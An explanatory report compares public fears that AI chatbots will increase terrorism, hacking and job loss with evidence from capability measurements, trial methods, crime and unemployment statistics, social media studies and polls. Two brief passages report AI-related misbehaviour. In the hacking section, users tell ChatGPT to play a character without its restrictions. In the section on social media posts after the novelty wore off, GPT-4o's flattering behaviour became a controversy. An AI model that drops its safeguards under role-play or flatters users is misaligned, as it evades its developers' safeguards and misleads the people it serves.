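# Public fears that AI chatbots will increase terrorism, hacking and unemployment, compared with the evidence

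## What do people fear, and what would count as evidence?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have said, in surveys and on social media, that AI chatbots will help terrorists, help hackers and other criminals, and take people's jobs. Some imagine a chatbot explaining to an angry loner how to build a bomb or grow a dangerous germ. Others worry that anyone will be able to order malicious software in plain English, or that a scammer will phone them in the faked voice of a relative who needs money. People who fear for jobs expect a program that drafts letters, answers customers and writes code to cost an employer less than the person who does that work now.

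### From answering questions to doing tasks

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, code and other output. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites, over many steps. The first ChatGPT only wrote replies, and a person decided what to do with them. By late 2026 users could give an agent a long task and come back when it had finished.

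METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this change by the length of task a model can complete. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it, and then calculate the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, which they call the 50% time horizon. According to *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, the horizon was 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models had reached about 50 minutes, with the horizon doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The confidence interval was wide, from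 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months.

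The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes much faster than the human did. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The experts also started each task without prior context, as a new employee would. For these reasons, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Models do less well on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use, the staff judged none of them good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her own organisation, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Faisal also cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based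 on the companies' internal data, that the horizon on real-world tasks at 80% reliability was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. These figures can be consistent with a horizon of a week, which describes checkable tasks at 50% reliability rather than everyday work at 80%.

### Four claims in one sentence

In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey from 2025, a man in his forties wrote that AI's ability to fake faces and voices is "absolutely dangerous in the hands of criminals or other dishonest people". He may well be right, but it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. He could mean that criminals are doing this already, that AI makes it easier for them, that more people have become victims as a result, or that more will. Any sentence of the form "AI will increase X" can carry the same four claims:

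- Use: people are using AI for X.
- Uplift: AI helps people do X better than the other tools available to them, such as a search engine.
- Past rise: X now happens more often than it would have without AI.
- Future rise: X will happen more often as models improve or more people use them.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Someone who asks a chatbot where to buy fertiliser for a bomb has used AI for terrorism, even if a search engine would have given the same answer. A tool can make criminals more capable without crime rising, because few people want to commit the crime or because banks and police have better tools too. Crime and unemployment also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The lack of an increase up to 2026 doesn't rule out a steep one in 2028.

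### Documented cases

One solid case is enough to establish that people have used AI to commit a crime or replace workers. For crime, the evidence could be a court file that includes the defendant's chat history, or an AI company's account of the users it has banned. For jobs, it could be an employer's statement that software now does the work of a team it laid off, although the employer may have reasons to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

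Reported cases are a poor guide to how common misuse of AI is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that misuse of AI for fraud and blackmail is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), incident reports are also too scarce for robust statistics and may be of little use for judging newer models. Companies see only their own users and choose which cases to publish. No company has a record of what people do with a downloaded model on a home computer.

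Evidence of an increase also has to account for the base rate, which is how often an event happens in general, before considering a new cause. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all adults use a chatbot every week. If offenders resemble everyone else, about half of the people police arrest will have recent chats on their phones, including those whose crimes had nothing to do with a chatbot. As more people use chatbots, the number of crimes "involving AI" will rise even if the total number of crimes stays the same. A list of cases is therefore little evidence of an increase unless it is compared with the total number of crimes and the share of people who use chatbots.

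### Trials of uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with AI than with the other tools available. In an invented example, 30 of 100 volunteers complete a task with a chatbot and the web, 20 of 100 complete it with the web alone, and 5 of 100 complete it with no help. The uplift is 10 percentage points. A researcher who compared the chatbot and web group with the group that had no help would report 25 points, but 15 of those would come from the web. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about models that anyone can download, calls the same idea marginal risk.

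Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so two reports of it may have measured different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI institute ties the word to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison.

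The best evidence is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups with or without AI and compare the results. If people chose for themselves, those who used chatbots might do better only because they were already more skilled or determined. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly between the groups, apart from chance, so a large enough gap in results can be attributed to the AI.

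Trials that compare people with and without AI can mislead in several ways. The control group usually has ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, points out that search engines now have AI built in. Members of the control group can also use a chatbot at home. Both problems shrink the measured gap, so a trial can understate how much AI helps. Pay and motivation can change the results dramatically, and volunteers doing a legal task under supervision are not much like terrorists or ransomware gangs. If a trial with a few dozen people finds "no significant difference", it may simply have been too small to detect one. For a new claim of cause and effect, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05.

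Even a perfect trial covers only one model, one task and one kind of person. It can show that AI makes a harmful task easier, but not how many people will attempt it.

### Counts and counterfactuals

To show that AI has increased terrorism, hacking or unemployment, researchers must compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe the second, called the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it. They may extend the trend from before 2022, or compare places and occupations where people use AI heavily with others where they do not. Each method can go wrong. ChatGPT arrived while economies were still recovering from the pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of AI with those of the recovery. Crime figures also shift when victims become more willing to report crimes, or when police change what they count.

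Rare events are also difficult to assess because their yearly totals vary by chance. If a hypothetical country averages 100 terrorist attacks a year, and the attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. Totals of 92 one year and 109 the next would be unremarkable.

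The difference between two such years varies more than either year's total, because both totals vary by chance. The variances add up to 200, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 14. By the usual rule of thumb, a change has to exceed about two standard deviations, or 28 attacks, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If AI had caused 15 extra attacks, the harm would be terrible, but nobody could detect AI's effect from the two totals.

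A rise too small to detect may still be real. If the true average rose from 100 to 120 attacks a year, comparing two single years would detect it less than a third of the time. With five years on each side, the totals are about 500 and a rise of roughly 13% becomes detectable, but other conditions may also have changed by then. Real attacks also come in campaigns and inspire copycats, which makes the totals vary more than the Poisson model allows and raises the threshold further. Rises in common events are far easier to detect. By the same arithmetic, a country with 10,000 frauds a year could detect a rise of about 3%, if victims reported them consistently.

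Unemployment is the best-measured of the three. In the United States, interviewers try to reach about 60,000 eligible households every month for the Current Population Survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* defines people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. The unemployment rate is their share of everyone who is working or unemployed.

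The survey is noisy too. In September 2025, the unemployment rate had to change by at least 0.21 percentage points in a month for the change to be distinguishable from chance at 90% confidence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. A reported rise from 4.3% to 4.4% is therefore usually too small to distinguish from chance. Over twelve months, the threshold was 0.28 points, or about 476,000 people, according to the Bureau's *Statistical summary table* for November 2025. That is a rise of roughly 7% in the number of unemployed people. Attacks in the invented country would have to rise by about 23% to meet the same 90% standard.

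The monthly unemployment rate has become less precise because fewer people answer the survey behind it. The response rate fell from just over 90% to the upper 60s in 15 years, and in a *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026) the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that a net change of fewer than 50 answers could move the headline rate by 0.1 points. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, recommend looking at longer periods. Their *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) treats a move of at least 0.3 points over three months as much stronger evidence than any single month's change.

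The national unemployment rate can still miss what people fear. If AI affects one group first, the survey includes fewer people from that group, so a change must be larger to be distinguished from chance. For teenagers, the threshold for a twelve-month change was 2.56 points. A worker who loses a job to software and stops looking for another is no longer counted as unemployed. The rate also doesn't distinguish a lost job from one that an employer never created, at least for anyone who finds other work. Even a rise too large to be due to chance doesn't reveal its cause, since high interest rates and a wave of automation can produce the same figure.

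### Forecasts

Nobody has data on 2028, so the claim that harm will rise later rests on trends, models and expert judgment. Forecasts of what AI can do have at least had some testing. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate was that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, and METR's November update put the time horizon at about a 40-hour working week. A table in *AI Doubling Rate* that extends the older seven-month trend doesn't reach 40 hours until August 2027, nine months after that update. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its set of tasks and mostly estimated how long the new ones would take humans, but both forecasts underestimated progress.

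Forecasting harm requires several uncertain judgments. For terrorism, a forecaster has to judge whether people with violent aims will use the new tools, whether the companies' safeguards will stop them, and whether the plot would have failed for some other reason. For jobs, the judgments include how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new work will appear. Each judgment adds room for error, and a forecast that gives neither a number nor a date can't be proved wrong.

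Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for better data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Rapid progress in AI makes the dilemma worse. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a trial that takes a year to run and publish will have tested a much weaker tool than the one in use when the results appear.

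## What do social media users say about AI, crime and jobs?

Since late 2022, people have written millions of posts about chatbots on Twitter (now X), Reddit and YouTube. Of the three fears, researchers find job loss most often in these posts. Hacking also appears, usually mixed with worries about privacy. None of the studies of ChatGPT's first fifteen months lists terrorism as a theme. These results depend heavily on how each team collected and sorted the posts, because a collection of four million tweets is too large for people to read in full.

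### Collecting the posts

Most researchers choose posts by keyword. Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, collected all 4,251,662 English-language tweets that contained the word "ChatGPT" between 1 December 2022 and 1 March 2023. Other teams narrow the search. Heaton, Clos and colleagues (2024), in *The ChatGPT bot is causing panic now*, found that "ChatGPT" alone returned too many tweets to analyse, so they searched for phrases such as "chatgpt algorithm", "chatgpt model" and "chatgpt @openai". They got 88,058 tweets, but someone complaining that they had lost their job to a chatbot would rarely use those phrases.

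For *ChatGPT in the public eye* (2024), Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues collected 368,359 tweets from February to June 2023 by searching for "ChatGPT" together with words of judgement, such as "great", "impressed", "fake", "damage" and "dangerous". Their search left out tweets that contained no word on their list, so the share of critical tweets in their collection does not show how common criticism was among all tweets about ChatGPT.

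Researchers can also choose a place where people talk online and study what they say there. Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou (2025), in *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected comments under 44 popular YouTube videos from outlets such as CNBC, BBC News and TED. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, which opened a day after the chatbot was released.

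Researchers remove more posts when they clean the data. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023, *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*) began with 462,980 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT. They deleted duplicates, cryptocurrency advertisements and everything from the most active 1% of accounts, which they treated as bots, leaving 314,645. Mahmoud and colleagues dropped comments shorter than 50 characters as meaningless, which cut their collection by almost a third, to 21,817. That rule would delete a comment such as "AI will take all our jobs", which has 25 characters.

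### Sorting posts into topics

Topic modelling is a statistical method that groups texts by the words that occur together. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Four invented posts show how it works:

1. My boss fired the writers.
2. The writers are gone and my boss is thrilled.
3. Hackers are selling malware.
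4. Hackers sent my boss malware.

The program ignores word order and discards very common words, such as "my" and "the". Many researchers also remove words too rare to form a pattern. That leaves "boss" and "writers" in posts 1 and 2, "hackers" and "malware" in post 3, and "hackers", "boss" and "malware" in post 4.

Suppose the researcher asks for two topics, A and B. In one common procedure, the program assigns each word to A or B at random and then goes through the words many times. Each time, it tends to move a word to the topic that is already common in the same post and already contains the same word elsewhere. After enough rounds, "boss" and "writers" will usually end up in A, and "hackers" and "malware" in B. Post 4 is then one third A and two thirds B.

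The program is looking for the word lists and mixtures that make the real posts as probable as possible, using this rule:

P(word | post) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | post)

The sum runs over all the topics. "Boss" accounts for three of the five words in A, or 60%, and none of the words in B. In a post that is one third A, the model therefore expects "boss" to make up 60% × 1/3, or 20%, of the words. (Real programs also give every word a small chance of appearing in every topic.)

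The result is a set of word lists without names. A person has to decide whether "boss, writers" means job loss or bad managers.

A fifth post might say, "Terrorists could ask a chatbot for help." None of its words occurs in the other four, so the program either discards them as too rare or scatters them between A and B. No terrorism topic appears, although one post in five is about terrorism. In a real collection, a rare subject can disappear in the same way, even if hundreds of people wrote about it.

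The researcher also chooses the number of topics. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit*, compared different numbers using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the words in the posts. Eight topics gave the best score, but the word lists made little sense, so they settled on seven. They grouped two of the lists under the heading "Impacts on Society", one that included "world", "market", "game", "jobs" and "impact", and another that began "gif, admit, gypsy, wide, care".

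The title of *What are Public Concerns about ChatGPT?* (2023), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, can also mislead, because most of the "concerns" the paper gives as examples from Twitter aren't plainly worries. People were clearly worried about students cheating, but the other examples are Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the growing number of users and the technology behind the chatbot.

Newer methods compare the meaning of whole posts. Koonchanok and colleagues converted each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped tweets with similar numbers. They found 101 topics, but 48.89% of the tweets fitted none of them. They left these tweets ungrouped because assigning each to its nearest topic would have made the topics less coherent.

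Cohen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the 178,416 tweets that remained after cleaning. ChatGPT first read about 2,000 of the tweets with the most views, likes, replies and retweets, and gave each topic it identified a short title. It then merged the 62 titles into five groups and assigned every tweet to one of them or to "Other". Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own, with a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But because the titles came from the most popular tweets, a worry that many people expressed in tweets that drew little attention could have gone without a title.

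### Scoring the mood

Sentiment analysis labels each post as positive, negative or neutral. VADER, a widely used program, scores words from −4 to 4 using a dictionary. It adds up the scores in a post, adjusting for things like negation, and converts the total x to a number between −1 and 1 with the formula x / √(x² + 15). A result of 0.05 or more usually counts as positive. "Great" scores 3.1, so the invented sarcastic post "Great, another tool to take my job" gets about 0.62, which is clearly positive.

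Koonchanok and colleagues tested three such programs on 1,000 tweets that they had labelled by hand. The best program, a language model trained on tweets, labelled 67.6% of tweets correctly, averaged over the positive, neutral and negative categories. VADER scored about 51% and random guessing 32.8%. Even the best program found too few negative tweets.

The headline figures are hard to compare because the studies used such different tools. Koonchanok and colleagues classed 19% of tweets as negative, and Xu and colleagues, who combined VADER with a similar tool, classed 61.6% of Reddit entries as favourable. Mahmoud and colleagues classed 70% of YouTube comments as negative, using a model tuned on sentences from film reviews. YouTube commenters may well be more negative than Twitter users, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

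### The first fifteen months

Nearly all the early studies cover a period when chatbots only wrote replies and could not carry out long tasks. Koonchanok and colleagues could not follow the conversation past June 2023 because Twitter changed its data access rules that year. The table lists the themes each team reported.

| Study | Platform and dates | Posts | Job loss | Hacking | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
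| Ng and Chow | Twitter, Dec 2022–Mar 2023 | 4,251,662 | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Twitter, Nov 2022–Feb 2023 | 57,724 | Not among the examples | Not among the examples | Not among the examples |
| Heaton and colleagues | Twitter, Nov 2022–Mar 2023 | 88,058 | No | No | No |
| Koonchanok and colleagues | Twitter, Dec 2022–June 2023 | 314,645 | Yes, under 1.6% | "Cybersecurity", 1.6% | Not among the topics named |
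| Cohen and colleagues | Twitter, Feb–June 2023 | 178,416 | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit, June 2020–Aug 2023 | 23,773 | "Jobs" is one word in one topic | No | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | YouTube, Dec 2022–Feb 2024 | 21,817 | Yes, one of six themes | No | No |

In ChatGPT's first three months, Twitter users mostly wrote about what it could do and what it got wrong. Ng and Chow read the most-liked tweets from the six days when the number of tweets jumped most. People were excited that the chatbot had a million users, and annoyed that it invented facts. They swapped tips for using it at work, argued about students' essays and accused it of political and religious bias. They also gave it moral puzzles, such as whether to use a racial slur or set off an atomic bomb. Because Ng and Chow looked only at sudden jumps, they would have missed a worry that people mentioned steadily.

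Ng and Chow also listed the phrases that people used most each week. One of these, "outsourced Kenyan workers", concerned labour but had little to do with unemployment, as it referred to the people who had labelled data for the chatbot. In the same week "free employee" was among the most frequent positive phrases, so some people liked the same feature that others fear as a threat to their jobs.

Heaton and colleagues concluded that the panic in news coverage was mostly absent from Twitter. Their seven topics were human-like conversation, help with writing, training data, OpenAI's tools for developers, efficiency, business and cryptocurrency. The business topic was largely about whether ChatGPT would hurt Google. They also found some tweets about misuse when they read a sample by hand. Their search phrases favoured people interested in how the technology works, so the results are weak evidence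 about the public's fears.

Cohen and colleagues put 28.25% of the tweets they collected under "Concerns" and 13.59% under "Ethics", about 42% in total. The complaints were mainly about invented references, bland writing, offensive replies and political or gender bias. Their sentiment program rated 52% of the "Concerns" tweets and 42% of the "Ethics" tweets as negative, so only about a fifth of all the tweets were in one of these two categories and rated negative.

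### How people write about jobs

Job loss is a separate theme in two of the seven early studies. Koonchanok and colleagues found a "Jobs" topic on Twitter, one of only two in which negative tweets predominated in the first 12 weeks. Sentiment there changed little afterwards. They do not list it among the six most frequent topics, the smallest of which had 5,139 tweets, so it made up less than 1.6% of the collection. The true share of tweets about jobs may be higher, since almost half the tweets were not assigned a topic.

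The fear is much more prominent in comments under YouTube videos. Mahmoud and colleagues had two researchers independently read and code the comments, and jobs and the economy became one of their six themes. The other five were AI's power to solve big problems, its lack of creativity and feeling, misinformation, threats to humanity's survival, and surveillance.

Commenters raised several concerns about jobs. One asked how people would earn a living and spend enough to keep the economy going if AI replaced 40% of the workforce. Another asked why OpenAI was destroying jobs when it could be curing cancer. A third objected that a handful of people were making everyone obsolete without a vote. A fourth predicted that companies would turn human services into monthly subscriptions, with all the money going to one owner. People in creative work wrote about their own careers, including a 3D artist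 and teacher who had expected to have until 2030 to prepare and now thought it would be over the following year.

Most of these comments are about the future, not jobs the writers have already lost. Apart from the artist's, they rarely include a date that would let anyone check them. Several are also about fairness and power. The commenter who complained about the lack of a vote might be just as angry if unemployment never rose.

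The emotions in the comments support the same conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues used a program that detects emotions and found anger in 23% of comments and disgust in 17%, but fear in only 9%. Joy was the most common emotion, at 28%. These figures cover all six themes, so they do not show how people felt about jobs specifically, and the program is no better at detecting sarcasm than a sentiment scorer.

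Artists and writers may be more visible in this conversation than other workers. Koonchanok and colleagues matched users' profile descriptions to lists of occupations and found that people in arts and entertainment wrote 13% of the tweets, more than any other group. Cohen and colleagues looked up who wrote the most popular tweets and found that creative professionals and ordinary users dominated "Concerns", while academics and media commentators were prominent in "Ethics". Warehouse staff or call-centre workers may be equally worried but post less about ChatGPT.

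### How people write about hacking and misuse

The clearest sign that people fear hacking is the "Cybersecurity" topic that Koonchanok and colleagues found, which had 5,139 tweets, or 1.6% of the total and about 3.2% of the tweets that fitted a topic. It was among the five most frequent topics in every month from March to June 2023, and its tweets, like those about jobs, were mostly negative at first.

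The topic covers more than criminals writing malware. Koonchanok and colleagues' example tweet warns that ChatGPT threatens privacy, which is a complaint about what the company does with users' data. People with computing and mathematical jobs also discussed this topic more than any other, so some of the tweets may come from specialists discussing their work. The count does not distinguish these from tweets by members of the public who fear being hacked.

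YouTube commenters who worried about misuse wrote about propaganda, faked information, weapons and governments spying on their citizens, but hacking was not a theme. In the examples that Mahmoud and colleagues give, the dangerous user of AI is usually a state, a company or a political opponent, and rarely a criminal.

Other users wanted fewer safeguards. Ng and Chow describe people who told ChatGPT to play a character without its restrictions, then presented its answers as proof of hidden bias. In some of the tweets Cohen and colleagues collected, users complain that the chatbot is "woke" because it will joke about men but not about women. Filters meant to stop a chatbot from helping criminals can look like censorship to people with no criminal purpose.

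### Terrorism

Terrorism is not a theme in any of the early studies, so no figure is available for the share of posts about it. The closest matches are scattered remarks, such as one YouTube commenter's claim that a spy agency working with AI had helped terrorists to find and kill soldiers. Mahmoud and colleagues classed this complaint about the government under the theme of surveillance. Another commenter listed war among the existing uses of AI.

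The absence may mean that people seldom think about terrorism when they think about chatbots, or that they do but post about cheating students and wrong answers, which they meet in daily life. The methods would also hide a small number of posts about terrorism, as the fifth invented post showed. None of these studies searched for "terrorist" or "bomb" together with "ChatGPT", which would have been a simple way to count them.

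### After the novelty wore off

Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. Their program identified 128 recurring features of the posts, such as requests for help or mentions of therapy. A language model described each feature in plain English and then checked which posts had it. The team kept 86 features after removing those that were generic, rare or about images and product releases.

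They measured how the share of posts with each feature changed over time. To see whether a new product had affected the conversation, they fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and trusted a bend only if it appeared in at least half of them.

Two changes account for 80 of the 86 features, and neither concerns job loss, hacking or terrorism. ChatGPT became an ordinary product, and questions about how to use it gave way to complaints that it was not working properly. People also became emotionally involved with it. Posts about using it for therapy and feeling attached to it both began to climb in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Over the whole period, therapy appeared in 1.6% of posts and attachment in 2.1%.

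Predictions about what AI would do in future, which include most fears about jobs and crime, became much less common. Dai and colleagues suggest that people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings and stop when a subject becomes familiar, so the decline may not mean that people grew calmer. Someone who is certain that AI will take their job may have nothing new to say about it. Talk about particular uses, such as programming, may also have moved to specialised forums, and talk about jobs could have followed.

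Some worries did grow. Posts about privacy became more frequent as users shared more personal information. Among posts containing the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share that discussed chatbots' psychological effects rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. Fewer people were using those words by then, so the 24% is a share of a smaller number of posts.

Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring system that raises an alarm when a subject becomes significantly more common in social media posts. When run on the old posts, it would have detected the rise in emotional involvement by October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's flattering behaviour became a public controversy. This was possible because users noticed these effects in themselves and wrote about them. Crime is harder to detect this way, because a fraud victim seldom knows whether a chatbot wrote the message, and a person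 planning an attack has good reason not to post about it.

### Who posts, and how much they mean it

People who post about AI are an unrepresentative sample of the public. Dai and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are younger, more often male and white, and better educated than the population. Posters on r/ChatGPT have usually tried the product, so people who avoid chatbots out of fear are probably rare there. The Twitter and YouTube studies in the table relied on English-language posts, so they provide little evidence about opinion in most of the world.

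The number of posts is also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Ng and Chow counted retweets and replies along with original tweets, so one popular joke could count for more than thousands of separate tweets expressing worry. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a small group that cared a great deal produced a large share of the complaints. At least 30% of the posts complaining about the change in the following week involved emotional attachment or therapy, although OpenAI's own usage study, which Dai and colleagues cite, found that only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or emotional matters.

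Readers cannot tell from a post whether its author would say the same thing to an interviewer or has changed any plans because of the belief. The artist who expected to lose a career within a year may have retrained or may have been venting. Millions of others who never posted could hold the same belief, and estimating how many do requires a survey of a random sample.

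## How many people share these fears?

About seven in ten American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and about three in ten workers worry about their own jobs. Most people say they are concerned about AI cyberattacks when pollsters ask. Pollsters have rarely asked whether chatbots will help terrorists. The figures depend on who answered each survey and how the pollster worded the question.

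### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from the whole population. Quinnipiac University's polling institute, for example, dials randomly generated phone numbers. Pew Research Center recruits a large panel, mostly by writing to random addresses, and then surveys its members online. Some groups answer more often than others, so pollsters weight the results. If people under 30 give 10% of the answers but make up 20% of adults, each of their answers counts double.

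Chance still affects the result. If a share p of n randomly chosen people gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. For a result of 50%, a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. Quinnipiac reported 3.3 because weighting makes a sample less precise. The poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 people.

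Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel. Weighting can correct the panel's mix of ages, but it can't correct for the kind of person who joins or for people who click through the questions without reading them. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left opt-in polls out of a comparison of American surveys and cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

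### How wording changes the answer

Many people choose a middle answer when a poll includes one. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% chose the middle answer and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. More good was the answer of 34%, and 55% said more harm.

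All five random-sample surveys in Roser's comparison found more negative than positive answers, but the size of the gap varied with the wording. Quoting only one figure could therefore make AI look unpopular (9%) or popular (34%). Part of the difference comes from what the questions asked about, since a person may be uneasy about AI in general and still find it useful.

Pollsters can also lead people by giving them a reason to choose one answer. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, describe a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. When Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, 39% were in favour and 48% against. When it asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

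### Fewer jobs in the country

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults on its random panel whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. McClain and Park report that 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% said more, the same as in 2024. The share who expected little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who were unsure fell from 16% to 14%.

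The share of people who expected fewer jobs rose most among those under 30, from 61% to 73%. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 58% to 63%.

Quinnipiac asked a similar question without a time limit, about whether advances in AI would increase or decrease "the number of job opportunities for people" or make little difference. In March 2026, 70% expected a decrease, up from 56% in April 2025, while 18% expected little difference and 7% an increase. The two pollsters' 2026 figures are almost identical, although they used different wording and reached people in different ways. Quinnipiac's rise looks much faster, but Pew gives no figure for 2025, so most of Pew's increase may also have come in the last year.

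Young adults were the most pessimistic in Quinnipiac's poll, too. Among those born from 1997 to 2008, 81% thought a decrease in jobs was likely, compared with 57% of those born before 1946. White-collar and blue-collar workers hardly differed, at 71% and 73%.

British opinion is similar. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an Opinium survey of 2,000 UK adults, conducted from 16 to 29 April. In the survey, 57% said AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and lead to widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many as it eliminated. Some 22% thought jobs would disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. Widespread unemployment is a much stronger prediction than "fewer jobs", so the British figure is arguably the gloomier one. King's calls the sample nationally representative because Opinium weighted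 it by age, education, past votes and other characteristics, which is a weaker guarantee than random selection.

King's also asked the public about two well-known predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned in 2025 that AI might wipe out 50% of entry-level office jobs by 2030, and 56% agreed. Only 25% agreed with the World Economic Forum that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. People tend to agree with statements in polls, but that can't explain why far more of them agreed with the first prediction than the second.

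### Fear for one's own job

Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. According to the trend table in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, 24% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI "may make your job obsolete". The share was 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, when 48% were not concerned at all.

Gallup asks a broader question, about technology in general. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup surveyed them by phone from 3 to 24 August. *Poll: More than a Quarter of Americans Worry about Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026, in Chinese), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that the share was 13% in 2017, and that in 2026 it was 34% among workers aged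 18 to 44 and 19% among older workers. In the same survey, 33% worried about a cut in their benefits and 24% about a layoff, so technology was about as common a worry as a layoff.

Gallup's figure rose from 20% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but the rise is uncertain because only 507 of the 1,200 adults surveyed had a job. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of up to six points for that group. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the one-year rise is at the edge of what chance could produce, though the doubling since 2017 is well beyond it. Quinnipiac found a similar rise between 2025 and 2026 among a larger group of workers, which makes chance a less likely explanation for Gallup's.

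A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, chosen at random from a national voter file, shows the same gap between fear for the country and fear for oneself. In the poll, taken from 20 to 23 March 2026, 59% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and 7% expected the opposite. Only 31% of voters with a job worried that they would lose it to AI in that time.

| Poll | Expect AI to reduce jobs in the country | Workers worried about their own job |
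|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US, April 2025 | 56% | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, US, March 2026 | 70% | 30% |
| Fox News, US, March 2026 | 59% | 31% |
| King's College London, UK, April 2026 | 57% | 38% |

*What does the public think about AI*, the research organisation GovAI's review of polls, found that a minority of people in many countries were concerned, while most people in North America and Europe did not expect to lose their own jobs.

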